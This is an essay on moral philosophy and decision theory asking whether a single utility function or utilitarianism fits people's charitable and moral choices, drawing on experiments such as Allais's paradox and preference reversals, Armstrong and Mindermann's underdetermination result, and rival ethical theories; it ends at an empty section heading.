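Even if giving to charity is optional, people who give may still have a duty to choose the charity that does more good. Nobody has to run into a burning building to rescue children. But if a man does run in, and could carry out two children as easily as one, it would be wrong of him to leave the second behind. Many people who think they may choose a charity by taste would probably agree about the fire. They may see the two cases differently because the second child is in plain view, whereas donors never see the people they could have helped.

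Partiality doesn't explain much of this indifference either. Suppose a donor knows that £100 would help one person through a charity she likes, or give ten people the same help through another. If she chose the first and cared only about outcomes, she would have to value that one person more than the other ten together. On the illustrative curve, someone would forgo less than six times as much for her closest friend as for the hundredth person on her list. Yet the people helped by either charity are usually strangers to her. They may differ in nationality, which mattered to many survey respondents, but most respondents showed only moderate favouritism, so a tenfold preference between strangers is hard to explain this way. She probably cares about something besides the recipients, such as a disease that killed her father, or the kind of person she can be by giving.

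## Can one person's choices be described by a single utility function?

A donor who supports cancer research because the disease killed her father may have a utility function even though she is not maximising total wellbeing. The function can give weight to anything she cares about, including her father's memory and the pleasure of giving. But it can't represent a ranking of her options that has gaps or contradicts itself.

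People's choices are often consistent within one kind of task, as Andreoni and Miller found when they varied the price of giving. They are much less consistent across different kinds of tasks, even when the options are the same.

### Four conditions

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose Mary is the executor of a will that leaves £50,000 to a good cause of her choice, and she can't decide between a hospice and a school for deaf children. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 for the hospice would make her prefer it. If she still can't decide with the extra £100, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments in which people have such gaps.

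According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many people think that rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually makes and does not require her to compare every pair of options. But most decision theorists add that she should be able to fill in the missing comparisons without contradicting herself.

Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. Suppose Mary also has one scholarship to award, and she ranks three applicants on three criteria:

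| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Ada | Ben | Cem |
| Talent | Ben | Cem | Ada |
| Time on the waiting list | Cem | Ada | Ben |

If she prefers whichever of two applicants does better on most criteria, she will prefer Ada to Ben, Ben to Cem, and Cem to Ada. She has a sensible reason for each preference, but no assignment of numbers to the applicants can represent all three. The cycle arises because she never decides how much more talent would make up for less need.

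If the number of options is finite, completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function. Mary could list the options from worst to best and number them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed two more conditions, continuity and independence, to represent preferences among gambles by expected utility.

Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they consider some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. For example, A could be a town fireworks display at which nobody gets hurt, B no display, and C a display at which a spectator dies. A mayor who says that no amount of fun could justify even the smallest risk to life violates continuity. To be consistent, he would also have to cancel every parade and close the swimming pool.

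Independence means that if someone likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a chance of A at least as much as the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two equally suitable patients. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would much rather toss a coin than simply pick one. If giving the kidney to either patient has a utility of 10, the coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. No utility function that depends only on who gets the kidney can give the coin toss a higher expected utility than picking a patient. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to criticise Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. A utilitarian would also toss the coin if it avoided resentment, but not because the patients deserve an equal chance.

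### Choices that contradict each other

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* treats expected utility as the standard model of choice and then describes its best-known failures. One of these is due to the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In a common version, a person draws one of 100 tickets and makes two choices, one between 1A and 1B and the other between 2A and 2B:

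| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose 1A because it makes them rich for certain. They also choose 2B, because both options in the second pair will probably pay nothing and 2B has the larger prize. But within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same under either option, and without that column the two pairs are identical.

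The algebra makes the contradiction plain. Let *u*(1) be the utility of $1 million, *u*(5) that of $5 million and *u*(0) that of nothing. Choosing 1A over 1B implies that

*u*(1) > 0.89·*u*(1) + 0.10·*u*(5) + 0.01·*u*(0), and so 0.11·*u*(1) > 0.10·*u*(5) + 0.01·*u*(0).

Choosing 2B over 2A implies exactly the reverse, that 0.10·*u*(5) + 0.01·*u*(0) > 0.11·*u*(1).

If the prizes are lives instead, with 100 people saved in place of each $1 million, 1A saves 100 people for certain and 1B saves 139 on average, while 2A saves 11 on average and 2B saves 50. A utilitarian who maximises the expected number of lives saved would choose 1B and 2B. Someone who prefers the certain rescue in 1A and the larger possible rescue in 2B is not maximising that number.

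It isn't obvious that she is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers to Allais's problem were rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A defender of the usual choices can also say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain million. If "nothing, when I could have had a million" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", the contradiction disappears. But if outcomes can include how the chooser feels about the options she rejected, hardly any choices could ever contradict each other. (Moral philosophers make a similar move, called consequentializing, when they restate a theory of duties as the pursuit of suitably described outcomes.)

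Preference reversals are a more basic problem, because people seem to rank the same two gambles in opposite orders. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported them in 1971. They compared bets that offer a high chance of a modest prize with bets that offer a low chance of a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that the safer bet is a 90% chance of £10 and the longer shot is a 20% chance of £45. Both are worth £9 on average. A typical participant would choose the safer bet. But when the experimenter asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she might say £8.50 for the safer one and £12 for the long shot. Her answers then imply that

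the safer bet is at least as good as the long shot, which is as good as £12, which is better than £8.50, which is as good as the safer bet.

Experimenters usually draw an offer at random to discourage people from overstating the lowest price at which they would sell a bet. If the offer is above a participant's price, she sells at the offer, and otherwise she keeps the bet. Asking for more than the bet is worth to her can only lose her a good sale.

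In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the psychologists' findings, at least as they applied to economics. They varied the procedure to test other explanations, but the reversals persisted (Collins and James, 2015). Grether and Plott wrote that, taken at face value, the findings suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices".

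Later evidence suggests that this is too strong. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) reports that when people priced bets in repeated auctions, the systematic pattern of reversals had disappeared by the fifth round. The answers of people who priced the bets on their own were similar to the bidders' in the first round but not in the fifth. Competition and feedback can therefore make people more consistent, but people rarely get that kind of practice when they decide how much to do for strangers.

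A common explanation of the reversals is that people focus on the prizes when asked for a price, because both are in pounds, and give the odds more weight when choosing. The form of the question can also affect how people weigh money against lives. In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic published an experiment about two road-safety programmes, an expensive one and a cheaper one that saved fewer lives. When people chose between them, most preferred the expensive one. Other people saw all the figures except one of the costs, and had to fill in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Most gave answers that implied a preference for the cheaper one. The two methods would therefore give a researcher very different estimates of how much money these people thought a stranger's life was worth.

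### Refusing to compare

Some people reject the idea of weighing all their values against each other. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially money. They asked about acts such as destroying forests in a way that makes species extinct, or refusing a kidney transplant to someone who can't afford it. A respondent has a protected value if she says such an act is wrong however great the benefits. Baron and Spranca found that people with protected values tend to think the amount of harm matters little, so destroying a small forest is about as wrong as destroying a large one. These people also tend to care more about not doing the harm themselves than about how much of it happens.

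Almost nobody who holds a protected value acts as if it were worth infinitely more than anything else. Someone who did would devote her life to it, giving up every holiday and every meal out to make one extinction slightly less likely. A more plausible interpretation is that people with protected values accept a rule against taking part in certain acts, but the rule doesn't require them to give up their spare time. They may also be exaggerating. Someone who says that no benefit could justify cutting down an ancient wood may hesitate if the alternative is to let a village burn.

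In experiments published in 2000, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a boy called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it weighs a life against money. In another version, the administrator had to choose between Johnny and another boy who also needed a transplant. Tetlock calls this a tragic trade-off, because both options are sacred. Participants thought better of the administrator if he took a long time over the tragic choice, but worse of him if he took a long time over the taboo one, even if he saved Johnny in the end.

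A utilitarian can't accept this distinction. Suppose the hospital could use the million dollars to hire nurses who would save three other patients. Then the administrator is choosing between Johnny and three people whose names he doesn't know yet, and he ought to think hard about it. Describing the choice as money against a life leaves those three people out. Many people who disapprove of him presumably care about the other patients, but they react to a comparison between a child and a budget and may not consider what the money would buy.

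### Consistent answers to a war dilemma

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people can consistently weigh one group's lives against another's. The participants, 1,745 American adults recruited online in 2016, read about a war that country A was certain to win. Country A could bomb civilians in country B to make B surrender sooner, which would save soldiers on both sides.

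In one scenario, 6 million soldiers would die if A did not bomb civilians, and almost none would die if it killed 4 million civilians. Participants could also pick options in between, such as killing 2 million civilians and letting 3 million soldiers die. They said which option felt morally right, and did the same for twenty other scenarios with 2 to 7 million soldiers at risk. Each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so killing the most civilians always minimised total deaths.

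Every participant answered all 21 scenarios twice. In one set, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

In the version with conscripts and unwilling civilians, 17% of participants always minimised deaths, 14% never killed a civilian, and 6% switched between these extremes. The other 64% chose at least one compromise. When the soldiers had volunteered, only 10% always minimised deaths.

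The researchers applied the consistency test to each participant's 21 answers. A participant could violate it up to 152 times. These are the results for conscripts and unwilling civilians, along with those of simulated participants:

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Those who chose compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
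| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: react to the numbers as participants did on average, but otherwise at random | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: fully consistent except for one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The 71% figure includes people who gave the same extreme answer every time and so couldn't fail. The people who compromised are a better test, and they did better than simulated participants who made just one mistake.

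Guzmán and colleagues infer that the mind has a system for moral trade-offs that gives each possible outcome a level of "rightness" and picks the best one available, without conscious calculation. They present this as evidence against Greene's dual-process theory. Greene suggested that the prospect of killing innocent people sets off an alarm that forbids it, and that people cannot weigh this alarm against other considerations. If so, people would choose one extreme or the other.

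Greene replied that his dual-process theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that this misses their main point, that the compromises were consistent. They say that no version of the theory includes a mechanism that would produce this consistency.

The results count against the idea of an alarm that nothing can outweigh. They are weaker evidence for an optimising system, because some simple rules also pass the test. Suppose a participant always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. Apart from rounding, she makes the same choices as if she were maximising the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. She would pass without weighing civilians' lives against soldiers' lives. Her rule is a counterexample to Guzmán and colleagues' claim that no inflexible rule could produce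 consistent compromises. Participants can't all have used it, since on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But because such a rule can pass, passing is little evidence of how a person reached her answers.

Passing a consistency test doesn't show that a single utility function describes a person's choices. When Guzmán and colleagues changed who had been willing to take part in the war, 78% of participants changed some of their answers. The formula they fitted to the average answers implies that, when equal numbers of soldiers and civilians survived, one civilian's life was worth about 1.25 soldiers' lives if neither group was willing, 2.1 if the soldiers had volunteered, and 1 if the civilians had supported the war. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people construct a new ranking for each situation and then discard it.

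These shifts make moral sense, since most people think volunteers have accepted some of the risk. A single function could cover all the versions if it counted a volunteer's death as a different outcome from a conscript's. That function would not be utilitarian, though, because a volunteer loses as much by dying as a conscript does. Every answer also concerned an imaginary war in which the participant had nothing to lose.

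People can be consistent within a task even if an irrelevant detail influenced their first answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. A participant with high digits might offer too much for every bottle and still rank the bottles sensibly. This helps to reconcile the consistent answers with the preference reversals, because Guzmán and colleagues asked the same question 21 times and changed only the numbers, while Lichtenstein and Slovic changed the kind of question.

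### Why orderly behaviour does not reveal values

Even if someone's behaviour were perfectly orderly and an observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, he could not tell from her behaviour alone what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this while studying how a machine might learn people's goals by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

One model splits a person into two parts. Her reward function, *R*, measures how much she wants each result. Her planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and tries to work out both parts.

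Suppose Ruth puts £5 in a charity box every time she passes one. She may be fully rational and want the charity to have the money, in which case her reward *R* is 1 for giving and −1 for walking on. But she would behave the same way if she hated the charity and were perfectly anti-rational, always doing whatever served her goals worst. *R* would then be −1 for giving and 1 for walking on. She might also want nothing and give out of habit.

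| What Ruth wants | How she acts on it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The charity to have the money (*R*) | Does what serves her goal best | Gives £5 |
| The charity not to have it (−*R*) | Does what serves her goal worst | Gives £5 |
| Nothing | Gives regardless of what she wants | Gives £5 |

The same trick works for any behaviour. Every planner *p* has an opposite, −*p*, that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Given −*R*, the opposite planner does what *p* does given *R*, because the two minus signs cancel. More generally, any reward function can fit any behaviour, because some planner always maps that reward function to that behaviour.

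How best to help Ruth depends on which account is true. A friend who believed the first would tell her where to find more charity boxes, but if the second were true, that would be the worst thing he could do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the observed person's behaviour makes his loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists regularly choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, but here that preference would tend to favour the wrong account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of each account by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The anti-rational account needs only two extra minus signs, so it is hardly longer than the rational one, though it may seem much more complicated. The account on which Ruth wants nothing is among the shortest of all, because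 it contains little besides a description of her behaviour. A realistic account would be longer, because it would also have to say how strong each of her biases is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect her more when she buys chocolate than when she buys wine.

The argument has two limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages in which steps like adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, which they support with arguments but do not prove.

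Nobody seriously thinks that Ruth is anti-rational, but a milder version of the problem affects much of the evidence about generosity. Suppose a donor behaves as if her weight on a stranger's wellbeing were 0.02. That may be how much she cares, or her weight may be 0.2 but distant suffering is so easy to forget that only a tenth of that weight affects her decisions. Her donations would be the same either way, because 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. In the first case she is getting what she wants, but in the second she is failing by her own standards and might be grateful for a reminder.

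### Reading other people

In everyday life, we seem to infer what people want from their behavior alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is impossible. If a man burns the dinner and swears, everyone in the house knows that he didn't want to burn it. He will agree, and they can predict that he will set a timer tomorrow.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in judgements like this. They attribute the agreement to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which people do not learn from observation alone. A person can also use her own mind as a guide to someone else's, which works well because human minds are alike. This is a good reason not to be sceptical about other people's preferences in general, but behaviour still reveals values only to an observer who already assumes something about how people think.

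The shared assumptions also can't settle questions on which people disagree. Everyone agrees about the burnt dinner, but not about whether a rich man who gives nothing is selfish, thoughtless or badly informed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more specific assumption, that apparent mistakes mostly come from reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. This makes the anti-rational Ruth implausible, because always finding the worst option takes as much effort as always finding the best and does her no good. It is also a reason to give more weight to decisions people have thought about longer. If the donor gives much more after a week's reflection, her earlier donations probably understated how much she cares. If she doesn't, that is some evidence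 that she really gives strangers little weight. But she may have forgotten about them again, and an observer still has to bring the assumption to the evidence.

### Choosing against one's preferences

The economist Amartya Sen argued in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* that economists should not use a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what she wants and what is good for her, because these can differ even if she makes no mistakes.

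Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy, and helping him will make you feel better. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose an option that is worse for her than another available to her.

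He illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy tells the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair and says he would have taken the small one. The other asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend eat the large one, he has no reason to complain. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, while still wanting the large one. In that case, an observer who saw him take the small apple would have been wrong to infer that he preferred it.

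An economist can reply that the boy preferred taking the small apple politely to taking the large one rudely. This works as a description of his choice, but it uses "preference" for whatever moves a person to act, so we can't infer from his preference what would make his life go better. A utilitarian who added up such preferences would mistake the boy's good manners for a taste for small apples.

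Whether a choice is polite also depends on what else is available. Taking a small apple is polite only if it leaves a larger one for someone else. Similarly, some participants in List's dictator game stopped giving money once they could also take it. A ranking of the apples alone can't describe this kind of behavior.

Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, her ethical preferences and the preferences that guide her daily life. Sen thought two were too few, because loyalty to a family, a class or a trade union falls between pure self-interest and concern for everyone. He proposed that people also rank their rankings. A woman might wish she cared more about strangers, and a list of her choices would not show this.

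### Preferences and the reasons behind them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, not as the choice itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ask what explains the preference. To prefer one option to another is only to judge it better in some unspecified way. People usually have more specific reasons, such as that an act would be kind, honest or fair, and they work out their preferences from these reasons when they need them.

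People's reasons for their choices matter when circumstances change. Suppose two neighbours each give £20 a month to the local hospice and rank every other charity in town in the same order. One gives because she thinks dying people should not be in pain, the other because the nurses looked after his father. If the hospice replaces all its nurses, he may stop giving, but she will not. If a cheaper painkiller becomes available in poor countries, she may start sending money abroad, but he has no reason to. Their identical past preferences would not have helped anyone predict these differences.

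The reasons are hard to include in a utility function if, as researchers often assume, it adds up a score for each moment. Such a function can't easily represent a promise, because whether it is good for Anna to carry boxes on Saturday depends on what she told her brother on Tuesday. A utility function that ranks whole histories can include the promise. But without restrictions, it can also give a score of 1 to exactly what Anna did and 0 to everything else, which fits her behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

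Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model with three stages. A person evaluates her options separately by each value that seems relevant, then tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, and then decides. The weighing may leave some options unranked, as with Mary's hospice and school. Its result may also vary with the setting, which would fit the road-safety answers and the shifting weights on civilians and soldiers.

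A model whose weights change with the setting describes people more realistically than a single fixed function does, but it is harder to test because it can fit almost any set of choices after the fact. It is useful only if researchers specify in advance which settings will change which weights. Guzmán and colleagues did this when they predicted that people would accept more civilian deaths if the civilians had supported the war. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their model as a direction for research and do not claim to have shown that it predicts choices better.

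Even if they are right, a utilitarian can still hold that there is one scale for wellbeing. Mary may have no way to weigh comfort for the dying against education for deaf children, but one gift might do more good than the other.

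## Does another ethical theory fit people better, and does a bad fit refute a theory?

A utility function that ranks whole histories can describe almost anyone, including Anna, who kept her promise to her brother. Similarly, philosophers have found that they can rewrite nearly any ethical theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, given a suitable account of which outcomes are best.

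### Turning a rule into a ranking

This rewriting is called consequentializing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method, which is to take the features of an act that are relevant under a theory and "build them into the consequences". If a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialist version counts a broken promise as a bad part of the outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

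Suppose Anna has promised to help her brother move on Saturday and needs her van to do it. Her neighbours Bert and Carl have each promised to help someone else move, and they can't do it unless she lends them the van. If she lends it, they can keep their two promises, but she breaks hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a case with this structure. According to common morality, Anna should keep her promise, other things being equal.

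Simply giving every broken promise a penalty of 10 produces the opposite answer, because two broken promises are then worse than one. To get the answer right, consequentializers usually give each person her own ranking, in which her own broken promises count for more than other people's. Suppose that her own cost 30 and other people's cost 10:

| | Anna keeps the van | Anna lends the van |
|---|---|---|
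| Who breaks a promise | Bert and Carl | Anna |
| Score if every broken promise costs 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Score in Anna's ranking | −20 | −30 |
| Score in Bert's ranking | −40 | −10 |

Anna's ranking now favours keeping the van. Defenders of this move say it isn't just a trick, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But Bert ranks the same two outcomes the other way round, so Anna and Bert no longer share a goal.

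Brown thinks consequentializing fails at this point. He takes consequentialism to be the view that everyone ought to maximise a single thing, the good. He proves that a moral theory fits this view if and only if it meets three conditions. One is that the theory permits the same choices to anyone who faces the same options, which rules out separate rankings for Anna and Bert.

Another condition is that a person always has at least one permissible option. Suppose Anna has promised the same Saturday to both her brother and her sister. If her theory is that breaking a promise is always wrong, she will act wrongly whatever she does. A complete ranking of a finite number of options can't reproduce this verdict, because at least one option must rank highest and so be permissible.

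Brown calls the remaining condition dominance. If one act is right and another is wrong in the same situation, the second can't be right in any other situation where the first is available. Suppose a theory permits any act that produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as the best one available. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96, so the act that produces 100 is right and the act that produces 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the act that produces 80 becomes right, even though the act that produces 100 is still available. No fixed ranking of outcomes can give both verdicts. Some participants in List's dictator game seem to have violated the same condition, since they preferred giving money to keeping it until they could also take some.

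Consequentializers can reply by allowing more kinds of ranking. Many already accept rankings that differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to handle dilemmas with a circular ranking, in which every option is wrong because a better one is always available. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a shared ranking of outcomes that people consider in the first person, such as "I break my promise". *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), however, argues that consequentializing fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics, because it either leaves out something relevant in these theories or no longer produces a substantive form of consequentialism.

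The same trick can make a Kantian theory agree with a utilitarian one. Suppose a Kantian holds that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises pleasure, we have a Kantian theory that agrees with Bentham about every act, but this doesn't make Bentham a Kantian. Similarly, if a ranking of outcomes matches Anna's choices, it doesn't follow that she keeps her promises for the sake of outcomes. Ross thought that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong.

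So we can nearly always find some function that fits what people do or approve of, but the evidence counts against a short, impartial one, such as the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Anna's ranking needed a penalty of 30 for her own broken promises, a number chosen only because it gave the right answer. When we compare ethical theories as descriptions of people, we should count how many numbers like this each theory needs.

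### Five rivals

| Theory | What researchers must set for each person | What it predicts well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | Nothing | The quarter or so of students who never gave money away | Everyone else's gifts |
| Kantian concern | One number, usually with two more for inequality | Cooperation between strangers | Ordinary gifts, unless people also dislike inequality |
| Personal norms | One number, and a moral rating for every option | The effects of labels and extra options | Why people rate the options as they do |
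| Nash product | Nothing beyond a starting point | Compromises between other people | Partiality |
| Ross's duties | A weight for each duty, which may change with the case | Promise-keeping and reluctance to harm | The view that large sacrifices are optional |

Egoism, here the claim that people maximise their own payoffs, is the easiest theory to test because it has no parameters for researchers to adjust. It explained a surprising 68% of the data in the experiments Capraro and colleagues reviewed, but it can't explain why most students gave something. If a defender adds that people give because it feels good, she has to decide how good it feels to each person on each occasion, and a theory with that much freedom could explain any gift.

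### What if everyone did that?

Kant thought that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned a version of this idea into a formula. A person's utility is

(1 − κ) · (her payoff, given what the other person does) + κ · (her payoff if the other person did the same as she does),

where κ runs from 0 for an egoist to 1 for someone who asks only what would happen if everyone acted as she does.

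Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get £3 each if both cooperate and £1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets £4. Cooperating costs a player £1 whatever the other does, but she would get £2 more if both cooperated than if both defected. If she gives the £1 loss a weight of 1 − κ and the £2 gain a weight of κ, she cooperates when 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, or when κ is above one third. Her choice doesn't depend on whether she expects the other player to cooperate.

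Someone with a κ of 1 will often but not always act like a utilitarian. Suppose a fallen tree is blocking the road, and two neighbours could move it together but neither could alone. If one of them knows the other is staying in bed, going out would strain her back and do no good. A utilitarian would stay at home, but the full Kantian would go out anyway.

The formula also has trouble explaining ordinary gifts. Suppose two people are equally likely to be the dictator, who decides how to divide £10 between them. Each gets £5 on average whether both would keep everything or both would give half. Asking what would happen if everyone gave is therefore no reason to give, unless people also dislike risk or inequality.

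In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) used a laboratory experiment on social dilemmas to estimate participants' Kantian concern together with their attitudes to inequality. Two or three types of people described the participants well. Every type had some Kantian concern, combined with a dislike of being ahead, a dislike of being behind, or both. The types are less certain than the Kantian concern, since a draft of the paper (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021) described two types, one of which combined Kantian morality with spite. If the Kantian concern also appears in other experiments, some cooperation that looks like concern for a stranger's payoff may come from people asking "what if everyone did that?"

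### Doing what seems right

People also treat the same payoffs differently when something else about the choice changes. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) describes an experiment in which the proposer wanted to keep 8 units and give the other player 2. People were more likely to accept this when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all 10 than when it was to split the money equally. Accepting and rejecting had the same monetary results in both cases, so no theory based only on payoffs can explain the difference.

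Honesty is hard to explain with payoffs too. In some experiments, a lie would have benefited the liar and the other player equally, but a significant share of participants still told the truth. A utilitarian would have lied, unless she expected the lie to do harm outside the experiment.

Capraro and Perc propose that people want to do what they personally think is right, as well as wanting money. The utility of an act *a* is

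u(*a*) = v(*a*) + μ · P(*a*),

where v is the value of the money it brings, P is how right the person thinks it is, and μ is how much she cares about doing right.

Suppose a dictator is deciding whether to give away $2.50. On a scale of rightness from 0 to 1, she rates giving at 0.9 and keeping everything at 0.2, and her μ is $5. Giving is worth an extra 0.7 × $5, or $3.50, to her, which is more than the $2.50 she would give up, so she gives. If she could also take money from the other person, she might think keeping everything was fairly decent and rate it at 0.6. Giving would then be worth only an extra $1.50, and she would keep the $2.50. This reproduces the change in List's experiment that the payoff formulas couldn't explain.

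Researchers have also found that people who follow arbitrary rules more closely, in a task that affects nobody else, give more in dictator games. In one experiment, donations to charity rose by 44% when people first had to say what they thought was morally right. These results suggest that a general wish to do right affects generosity.

The formula's weakness is that it needs a rating for every option in every situation, even when only the wording changes. Researchers can ask people for these ratings, which is better than choosing them to fit the results. But participants may rate as right whatever they already want to do. Capraro and Perc also acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate the ratings without asking people.

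The formula leaves open what people think is right. It fits a utilitarian who is sometimes tempted by money, with P as the total wellbeing an act produces. So evidence for the formula is evidence that people's moral views influence them, but not of what those views are.

### The compromise people prefer

Contractualists think morality depends on what people could agree to. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested one version of this idea, the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. The researchers asked American adults to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals, each with different benefits for three equally large groups. The benefits were cheaper medical visits, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives.

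In one case, a proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. Another would cut it by $51 for every group. The unequal proposal has the larger total, $203 against $153, but the equal one has the larger product, 51 × 51 × 51 = 132,651 against 1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201. A third proposal had a smaller total and a smaller product than the equal one.

Participants chose the "best compromise", and most of them saw charts as well as the figures. One chart showed the total benefit as an area and the other showed the product as a volume. These are their choices when the two rules disagreed, with a final column for cases where both rules favoured the same proposal:

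| Charts | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger total | Chose neither | Followed both rules when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The larger product was clearly the more popular choice, even among people who saw the chart designed to show the total. It also did better than giving priority to the worst-off group or subtracting a penalty for inequality from the total. When the rules agreed, people who saw no charts did only a little better than the 33% expected from guessing, so they may have had trouble with the figures.

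This is less damaging to utilitarianism than it looks because, as Moore and colleagues point out, maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. The sharer, who might be a utilitarian, chose by maximising such a sum. However, a utilitarian should apply the logarithm to everything a group has, not just its gain. If each group already had $1,000 per person, the unequal proposal would have the larger product as well as the larger total, because 1,001 × 1,101 × 1,101 is more than 1,051 × 1,051 × 1,051. Participants seem to have treated the gains as if they were all that anyone had, as the equalisers may have done in Andreoni and Miller's experiment.

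The question may also have favoured agreement, because someone can think a proposal is the best compromise without thinking it would do the most good. Since no participant belonged to any of the groups, the experiment did not test how people weigh their own interests against a stranger's.

### Several duties at once

Ross thought in 1930 that no single principle could explain what people ought to do. He listed duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, distribute goods fairly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Each duty counts for or against an act, and when duties conflict, a person has to judge which matters most in the circumstances.

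Ross's theory matches much of what people say about morality. Anna ought to keep her promise even if working the shift would do slightly more good, but she should break it to save a child's life. The duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, so a person may refuse to kill one patient to save five. A utilitarian can explain such judgements only as useful habits, whereas Ross takes them at face value.

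But Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties, so his theory makes few precise predictions. We can predict that more people will approve of an act if it keeps a promise, but not how many more. His list also doesn't explain why people object so much more to pushing a man off a bridge than to dropping him through a trapdoor.

Ross's view may also be more demanding than common morality. If the duty to help others applies whenever no other duty outweighs it, people will rarely be free to do as they like with a spare afternoon. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) likewise calls both Ross's theory and simple consequentialism very demanding.

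None of these studies tests all five theories on the same choices, so we can't rank the theories fairly. Personal norms seem to cover the widest range of behaviour, but they also give researchers the most freedom. Ross's theory describes people's reasons better than any of the formulas, but is less useful for predicting what people will do. All the rivals except egoism allow some concern for other people's good, and differ from utilitarianism mainly in what else they include.

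### Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism

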